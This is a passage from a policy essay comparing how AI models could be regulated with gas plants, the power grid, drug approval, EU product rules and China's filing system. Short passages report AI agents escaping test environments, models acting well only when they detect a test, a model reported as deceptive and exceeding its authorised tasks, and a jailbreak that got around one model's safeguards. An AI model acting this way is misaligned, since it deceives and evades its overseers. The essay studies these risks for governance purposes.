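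Accidents at a gas plant are also limited in size. People felt the Kleen explosion 40 miles away, but everyone who died was in one building, and closing a valve would have stopped the gas. A bad reactor accident can force people to leave a whole region for decades. Accidents with many AI systems would be at least as limited as those at a gas plant. A model that sorts a company's email on the company's own computers can do little damage before someone switches it off. It is harder to say whether the most capable models are more like a gas plant or a reactor. Their developers can shut them down too, but Robinson pointed to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got out of their test environments and attacked outside targets. If someone copies a model's parameters, it can no longer be shut down from a single place.

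People also tend to notice a gas leak, because gas companies add a smell to it. The MIRI essay calls this kind of fault an evident failure and contrasts it with hidden failures, such as a safety valve that has stuck open without anyone noticing. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would have a hidden failure, and Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting tests.

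Gas plants also use standard equipment. The Board expected six manufacturers to supply all the gas turbines for American plants opening from 2010 to 2015 whose owners had reported their choice of manufacturer. Operators can use the lessons from a fault in one turbine for years on others of the same design. Similarly, a few companies make the most capable AI models, and many others build on them. A rule aimed at those few companies could reach most of the market, as General Electric's policy did. But a developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one can have abilities and faults the old one lacked. Past failures are therefore a less reliable guide for AI than for turbines.

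On this comparison, most AI products could reasonably have lighter rules than a gas plant. The case for light rules is much weaker for frontier models, because engineers understand them less well than turbines, their accidents could be much larger and their faults may stay hidden during tests. Having only a few suppliers would help a regulator, but not enough to offset these problems. Nuclear licensing may not work for frontier models, though, because the NRC requires an analysis of accidents, which engineers know how to produce for a reactor but AI developers cannot yet produce for a model.

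### The grid's standards body as a model for AI

When the California plant connects to the grid, its owner also has to follow the standards of NERC, an industry body. They cover, for example, testing the devices that disconnect a generator during a fault, protecting control systems from hackers and preparing for cold weather. Utilities founded NERC's forerunner in 1968, after a large blackout, and its rules were voluntary for decades. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the rules.

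Congress responded in 2005 by making such standards compulsory. NERC writes them and enforces them through regional bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one on a given subject. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

Christopher Covino, a policy adviser, proposed copying this arrangement for AI in a 2024 essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank. An industry body would write and enforce standards for AI developers, and a technically competent government agency would oversee it. He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could grow into that role. His argument was partly political. A California bill that originally proposed a new state agency had met strong opposition, and he thought Congress would reject anything similar. Republicans had, however, sponsored a bill for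 an industry-run regulator of water utilities' cybersecurity. He also thought developers might come to prefer self-regulation to direct government regulation.

Covino concedes that an industry body might set lax standards or go easy on its members. To prevent this, he wants strong government oversight and a formal role for outside groups. He also notes that the electricity industry took decades to develop its system.

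Power companies also have an unusually good reason to police one another, because a mistake at one utility can black out its neighbours within minutes. An AI developer might suffer from a rival's accident if the public turned against the whole industry, but it might also gain the rival's customers. Many utilities are monopolies that can recover the cost of safety through regulated prices, whereas an AI developer that spends an extra three months on safety may lose business to faster rivals.

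Even on the grid, the industry has sometimes been slow to adopt binding rules. After a freeze in 2011 disabled many power plants in Texas and the Southwest, NERC issued voluntary guidance on preparing for winter. In February 2021 a worse freeze shut down plants across Texas, especially gas plants, and more than 200 people died. Compulsory cold-weather standards for generators took effect only in 2023.

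Still, a private body can have better access to expertise than a government agency and can work faster. NFPA produced its ban on gas blows in under six months of work, while OSHA produced no rule in ten years. But NFPA lacked the power to make its standards binding, which Congress gave NERC in 2005. AI companies are now closer to NFPA's position than to NERC's. After a White House meeting in late September 2026, their executives said they had committed to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules, according to the AFP article carried by Japan Today. These promises resemble the ones utilities made to each other before the 2003 blackout.

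## What AI developers must already do before release

The promises AI executives made at the White House in September 2026 are voluntary, but some binding rules already apply to their models. No developer in the United States or the European Union needs government permission to release a general-purpose model. China comes closest to requiring such permission, for chatbots and other services open to the public.

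These rules and promises range from disclosure, through voluntary government testing and assessment by outsiders, to approval.

### State laws that require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by this estimate, which is below California's threshold.

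A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. By the day it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also report serious incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

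No official has to read any of this before release. The developer also writes the standard it is judged by, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one.

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Even under the ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state would have stepped in afterwards. Illinois has also passed a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

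The institute, a conservative think tank, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar case for California's law. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave the public unprotected if they wait. A disclosure law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, while the state checks their claims and collects evidence for later laws.

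Lighter rules like California's are a sensible way to prepare for approval regulation, since Carpenter and Ezell thought experience with such rules could help create the conditions for it. But their value depends on checking, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They don't regard the law as the final step in regulating AI.

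### Up to 30 days of federal review

The federal government's main measure is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

A developer that takes part can first ask the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials, based on classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical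 infrastructure, to get the model early and use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those other partners, so general release may come later. The rejected May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

The FDA also has 30 days to review the plan for a drug's first human trial, but it can order the company not to start. The June order gives the NSA no such power. It also contains a clause, like the one in the May draft, that forbids reading this part of the order as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance. Testing is therefore voluntary, and a developer can decline to take part, or hand over a model and release it whatever the reviewers find. The testing is also limited to hacking, so it would not cover a model that was poor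 at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

Some lawyers doubt that the review will stay voluntary in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggested that officials could use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. This is plausible, since many developers want government contracts and few would want a conflict with the NSA. If developers came to wait for the agency's agreement before every release, the country would have approval regulation without a law authorizing it or the deadlines and appeals that drug companies have.

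### The framework that the White House kept secret

The administration completed the framework in early August, according to a White House official who gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House then discussed it with technology companies. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models.

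The exemption may exist because open-weight models were less capable than the best American models at the time. But the NSA's threshold would already exclude any model that was not good enough at hacking, so the exemption matters only for open-weight models that pass the threshold. The government would have particular reason to examine those models, since nobody can recall the released copies.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the administration to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while open-source developers had largely been left out. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the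 Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, again described it as unpublished and listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. There is no sign that the White House has published it since.

It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published questions and some questions might reveal weaknesses in government systems. Neither reason applies to the rules on who is covered and what happens during the review. The FDA, for example, doesn't publish a company's confidential trial data while it reviews a drug, but it publishes guidance on what it expects.

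The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The FDA also does both, but the NSA's decisions are harder to trust because its standard is classified, which gives developers and outside scientists little basis for challenging them.

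### Voluntary testing and the promise of auditors

The Commerce Department also has a centre that tests models with their developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to such testing in 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS NewsHour, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has tested frontier models for three years but has no power over their release. It stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

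The September accord goes further: the companies that signed it promised to bring in outside auditors. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They also agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to have an independent board committee review reports on the company's controls. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

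The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the president's AI task force. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, had begun work in October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) gives the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

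The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The Next Web also reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Nothing in the published deadlines gives an AI auditor power comparable to that of a European notified body, which can keep a heart valve off the market by refusing to certify it.

Some critics want to replace these promises with mandatory federal standards and independent examiners inside the companies, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes.

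### Europe treats AI as a product

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is built like the EU's rules for toys, lifts and machinery. Those rules began as a way to let goods cross borders without a separate inspection in every country. The EU sets the essential requirements, and standards bodies write the technical details. A maker whose product meets the requirements puts the CE mark on it and may sell it in all member states. The AI Act uses the same legal basis, the EU's power to regulate its single market, and much of the same vocabulary. The Act's duties mostly begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, and it exempts research and development before that point.

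The Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and controlling access to public benefits. AI is also high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, as many medical devices do.

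Suppose a company builds software that ranks job applicants, using a general-purpose model from another developer. Before selling it, the company has to:

1. identify the risks, such as unfair rankings of older applicants, and reduce them;
2. check that the data it uses are suitable and look for bias;
3. test the software's accuracy and its resistance to errors and attacks;
4. design it so that a recruiter can understand and overrule it;
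5. write technical documentation and set up a quality management system;
6. sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the software in an EU database.

For this product, the company does the conformity assessment itself. Nobody outside the company has to see the test results before the sale, although national authorities can ask for them later and order the company to withdraw the product. The same is true of almost all uses on the Act's list. A notified body must assess some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and the notified body that already assesses a medical device generally assesses the AI in it too.

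A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But a change that the company described in its original assessment does not count as substantial, even when the system keeps learning after the sale. This is similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plan, and both cover only changes the company foresaw.

Classifying by use worked badly for general-purpose models, and the EU's legislators added separate rules for them late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared. Every developer of such a model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-weight models are exempt from some of this. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, even if the model is open-weight. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations,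 a tenth of California's threshold, so Llama 3.1 would be covered in Europe.

These developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will meet it, which can be well before release. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

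A code of practice from July 2025 details how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply. Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model, though in some cases it can send the full report up to 15 working days later. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified ones.

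For the most capable models, Europe requires testing and often outside assessment, but developers can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could make developers more careful before release, but the Commission has had them for only four months, which is too short a time to tell.

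The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
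| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards on time. A toy maker can check its own toy because a standard specifies how strong the seams must be. Without such a standard, a company has to decide for itself how accurate and fair its software needs to be, so its declaration means much less.

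### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, runs the system.

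A company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the administration's provincial office, together with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there review the documents and try out the service. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national office, which makes its own check and issues a filing number. An app that only connects to a model already on file can usually register with the province through a simpler process.

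The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks for companies to test for. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes terrorism, pornography and calls to overthrow the state. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
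|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that probe the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

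The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. No American or European rule for general-purpose models sets such concrete figures. They suit a regulator concerned with typical answers, but would be far too loose for a rare, disastrous one, since a service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 probing questions and still pass. The 2024 version of the requirements urged companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but set no pass mark for any of these.

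In practice, companies in China wait for permission to launch, even though the law calls this procedure a filing, which normally means handing in documents, and the national standard is formally only a recommendation. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the authorities let the first group of services launch. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company had failed its first review without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice, and passed on its second attempt after several months.

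China requires testing of AI services offered to the public and can veto their release, which makes this approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. The model itself does not need approval, because the Interim Measures exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in China. A company can therefore train a model, use it internally and publish its parameters without a filing.

The system has not kept many products off the market. The administration had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. It does not publish refusals, and nobody can count the services that companies never submitted. Peltzman's critics and defenders had the same difficulty counting drugs that never reached the market. Chinese developers have continued to release strong open-weight models, so the filing requirement has evidently not seriously harmed the industry, though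 it may have taken small companies months of work.

The evidence is better on what Chinese models will not discuss. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics much more often than models from elsewhere, and that their answers were shorter and less accurate when they did respond. The filing probably contributes to this, but Chinese companies were censored long before it existed, and their training data come partly from a censored internet. The study cannot separate these causes.

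The results look poor on other dangers. In September 2025, CAISSI, then called CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, and it tested downloaded copies of the model instead of the public service that Chinese officials review. But anyone in the world can download those copies, so it is also fair to criticize the filing system for not covering them.

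### What companies decide for themselves

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is the clearest recent case of a developer withholding a finished American model, and it involved no regulator. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

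OpenAI had a test with a pass mark and was willing to delay a model that failed, so pre-release tests can already produce a usable decision, at least when a model does badly enough. But OpenAI also wrote the test, interpreted the results and stood to lose money from the delay. No American law required anyone outside the company to agree that the successor was good enough.

Anthropic has delayed work at stages that most laws do not cover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and its methods for keeping models under control. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make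 AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and smaller-scale research continues.

A delay by one company may not change much if its rivals carry on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two or three days. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a model of AI progress, but a small effect makes sense. A company can also end its delay at any time, and competition gives it a reason to do so early.

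The table sets these company decisions beside the legal rules and voluntary schemes.

| Regime | Trigger | Test before release | Who judges | Power to refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, with similar laws in New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | In California, release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer's own risk assessment, which it summarises in public | The developer | None |
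| US executive order of June 2026 | The NSA finds that a model has advanced hacking abilities, and the developer takes part | Classified tests, with up to 30 days of government access | The NSA, on whether the model is covered | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The company signed | Internal monitoring and an outside audit, with no date for finishing it | The company, its board committee and the auditor it hires | None for the government or the auditor |
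| EU rules for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Conformity assessment | Usually the maker, sometimes a notified body | Only where a notified body must issue a certificate |
| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Usually training with more than 10²⁵ operations | Evaluations by the developer and often by outsiders | The developer, then the Commission | None in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
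| China's filing system | A public generative AI service that could influence opinion | The company's security assessment and officials' own checks | The Cyberspace Administration | Yes, for the public service |
| Companies' own decisions | The company's internal policy | Whatever the company chooses | The company | Yes, but the company can change its mind |

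## Deciding what would need approval: the model, the product or the company

A law that requires approval has to specify what needs approval. A drug company seeks approval for one molecule, at stated doses, for a stated disease. But a hospital's AI tool may combine one company's general-purpose model with another company's instructions and safety filters, and either company can change its part at any time.

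### How well AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval workable for drugs and devices. The regulator needs an identifiable product, identifiable firms, methods for measuring risk, ways to observe testing, ways to observe development, and an industry whose structure supports the other five.

AI best meets the condition about firms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have the heaviest duties under SB 53, California's disclosure law. But the number depends on the threshold the law sets. The research group Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models above the EU's much lower threshold for general-purpose models, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

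The product is much harder to identify. A regulator needs to know what the product is to tell when a firm must apply and to pool evidence. Surgeons can learn about a hip implant from thousands of patients because they all have the same implant, but two hospitals that use the same AI model with different instructions and filters may learn little from each other's mistakes. Drug law partly determines what the product is by defining what counts as a new drug. An AI law could do the same, but its definition would be more arbitrary.

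Methods for measuring risk are weak, especially for the catastrophic harms that people fear most.

Testing is hard to observe because developers do most of it on their own computers. A drug company must tell the FDA about a trial before it starts, and the hospitals involved also know. An AI developer can drop an embarrassing test without anyone outside noticing. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. SB 53 makes large developers summarise their risk assessments, but it does not require a list of every test. A law could fix much of the problem by making developers register important tests in advance.

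Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the data centre's owner may notice, which makes development partly observable. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. None of the governments it examined had an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported training runs.

AI has only a few leading developers, which helps a regulator, but it lacks the outside enforcement that medicine has. Doctors control who gets a prescription drug, and insurers generally pay only for products on their lists, so both enforce the FDA's decisions without working for it. Companies that build on AI models have no comparable gatekeepers, and they often know too little about the underlying model to test it well.

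### Why the lack of an intended use is the hardest problem

A drug's intended use determines what its trials must measure and which benefit the FDA weighs against the side effects.

A general-purpose model has no specific intended use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concluded that it isn't feasible to list the tasks that make a model general-purpose, so the Commission relies mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, to identify these models. SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's intended uses, but a developer could write "help with writing, coding and research", which no trial could test.

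Regulators can approve a product even if it has a wide range of purposes. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of general software for dispensing drugs, which regulators can approve because experts understand how it could cause harm. All of those harms also start when the maker distributes the product, and the FDA can prevent distribution. Harm from a general-purpose model, however, may start in its training data, during training, or in a product another company builds years later.

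The benefits are just as hard to judge. The FDA can accept serious side effects from a cancer drug because the patients who suffer them may also live longer. A model may save programmers time and also help someone plan a poisoning, and no trial could measure both effects on one scale.

More inspectors and better reporting could fix several gaps between AI and drugs, but not general-purpose AI's lack of a single testable use. Limiting a model to one such use would remove most of the reason for building it.

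The best solution is probably to define the harms instead of the uses. A regulator could ask whether a model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon, however the developer markets it. The NSA already does something similar for hacking. But a short list of catastrophic harms would not cover ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose. Someone who knows the setting has to check for those.

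### Approving the model or what people build on it

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes two approvals. The first would be for the model and would cover risks that could spread to every product built on it. The second would be for products in critical areas and would come from the agency that already regulates the area. An energy company, for example, would still have to apply to the energy regulator, but its application would be much easier if the model had already been approved. The institute took this idea from the FDA's treatment of off-the-shelf software in medical settings.

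Checking the model makes sense because its developer knows it best and can fix a fault once for everyone. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that advanced systems combine several models with other software. They imagine a capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own even though the two could be dangerous together.

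Approving each product would catch more of these combinations, since the regulator would test what customers get. The FDA wants to do this for generative medical devices. But there are far more products than models, and a regulator that approved only products would have to check for the same fault in the underlying model each time it reviewed a product built on it.

A rule based on use would require approval for certain activities, whatever the seller claims the product is for. A hospital would need permission to sort emergency patients with an ordinary chatbot, even if nobody had sold the chatbot for that purpose. This would avoid a gap in drug law, which lets doctors prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved. It would also let agencies that know hospitals or banks choose the tests.

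Rules based on use can easily cover too much. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs or services. It covered developers, distributors and any users that weren't small businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have had to write both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A short list of dangerous uses would avoid most of this problem, but it would still miss a model that sabotages its developer's work before the model goes on sale.

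### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would aim the law at large developers, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug already on sale seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. A model that runs on the developer's computers is more like the bank's product, because the developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time.

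Rules that apply to the whole company can also cover dangers that no test of a model would find. For example, a spy might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or the company might abolish the committee responsible for preventing such theft and sabotage.

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to the worry that smaller companies may eventually be able to build dangerous models too.

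A company's procedures also can't be tested the way a product can. Merck was an experienced drug company when it sold Vioxx, so approving a company once and trusting its later products would be a mistake. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what duties companies would have, which could range from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, but they don't propose one-time approval.

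Their most useful idea for an approval law is about disclosure. A large developer would report at regular intervals and whenever it made a decision likely to bring a big gain in ability or a serious risk, regardless of whether the company called this a new model, an update or a new product. A law could require permission for the same decisions. The developer and the regulator would still argue about what counts as a big gain, but that would be better than arguing about version numbers.

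The most promising design therefore combines all three. A company's size would determine whether it was covered, the regulator would approve the riskiest decisions about models, and existing agencies would approve products in areas such as medicine. This is more complicated than drug approval, but each regulator would have some chance of answering the questions it was given.

### Thresholds and falling costs

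Any of these schemes needs a threshold to exempt small projects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that applies extra scrutiny when a quantity exceeds a set value. The quantity has to be a compromise between what matters and what people can measure.

| Threshold | Example | When the developer knows | Effect of falling costs |
|---|---|---|---|
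| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Usually before training | Cheaper computing brings in more developers, while better methods let capable models stay below the line |
| Training cost | $100 million of computing in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed | Roughly, before training | Equally capable models drop below the line |
| Capability | The NSA's hacking tests | After tests on a trained model | None directly |

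Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years. In four years, the same run will cost $25 million. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would still cover it, and would also apply to the many smaller companies that could then afford it. A cost threshold of $100 million would no longer cover it, because only runs of more than 4 × 10²⁶ operations would cost that much. SB 1047 in its final form required a model to exceed both thresholds, so falling prices would have exempted models as powerful as those it was meant to cover.

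Better training methods can also produce highly capable models that fall below a compute threshold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends more time working through a question before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also says that the computing used in early training is becoming a less reliable guide, because later training and the computing used to run a model now matter more. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing compute-based regimes it reviewed attaches duties to the computing used when a model runs.

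Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the computing another model used to generate the training data. Companies near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the lower count.

Capability is closer to what the public cares about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have internal capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. But a regulator can't use test results to decide whether an untrained model needs permission. Developers also have a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities if finding them would bring the developers under the law.

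The EU uses both compute and capability. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train can seek an exemption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards don't qualify it for an exemption, because the European Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than proving there is none. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it is capable or influential enough. This is a sensible use of a crude number, as long as officials keep the threshold up to date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a fixed threshold falls behind by a factor of 16 in two years.

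California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this.

### When an update becomes a new model

If approval applied only to major training runs, there would be few applications. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that only a few companies would carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. But developers also update models between those runs.

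The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, whatever changes the developer makes later, including after release. The developer must keep assessing the risks, but the changed model doesn't count as a new one. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and lets large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Neither definition would work well in an approval law, because the European one would let a single approval cover years of changes and the Californian one would let the applicant decide when to apply.

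California counts later training towards its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a model is first trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each update uses another 3 × 10²⁴, the fourth update brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, updates it four times in the following year, and sells it as a chatbot and as a coding agent. Another company uses the model to build a hospital tool that suggests diagnoses and checks drug doses, which the law lists as two high-risk uses. All three products switch to each new version, and every version needs approval.

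Suppose the regulator also accepts advance plans for updates, like the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Three updates improve accuracy in ways the plan describes. The fourth lets the model work unattended for hours, which the plan does not cover.

| What needs approval | At launch | For four updates | Total | Total with an advance plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
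| Each product | 3 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| Each listed use | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| The model and the hospital tool | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| The company | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The company's total is low because nobody approves the individual versions. If the regulator also had to approve major decisions, the fourth update would probably raise that total to two. The total for uses could be much higher, reaching 1,000 in the year without a plan if 100 hospitals each had to apply for both uses.

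An advance plan would mainly reduce waiting. A 510(k) clearance usually takes four to six months, so a developer that updates its model every three months would have the next version ready before the regulator had decided on the last one. Under product approval, the plan would cut the companies' applications from 15 to six, but they would still have to test all 15 combinations of product and version. Most of the cost of approval comes from testing, so the financial saving might be modest.

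A plan also works only if the developer can predict what an update will do. An update meant to improve coding might make the model better at hacking, and the developer would have to test for that before knowing whether the plan still applied. The regulator should compare each version with the one it originally approved, not just the previous one. Otherwise a series of small updates could add up to a model very different from the approved one, as happened with the hip implants.

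More simply, the hospital tool's maker could stay on the approved version and skip most updates, if the developer agreed to keep that version running.

### Open-weight models that other people change

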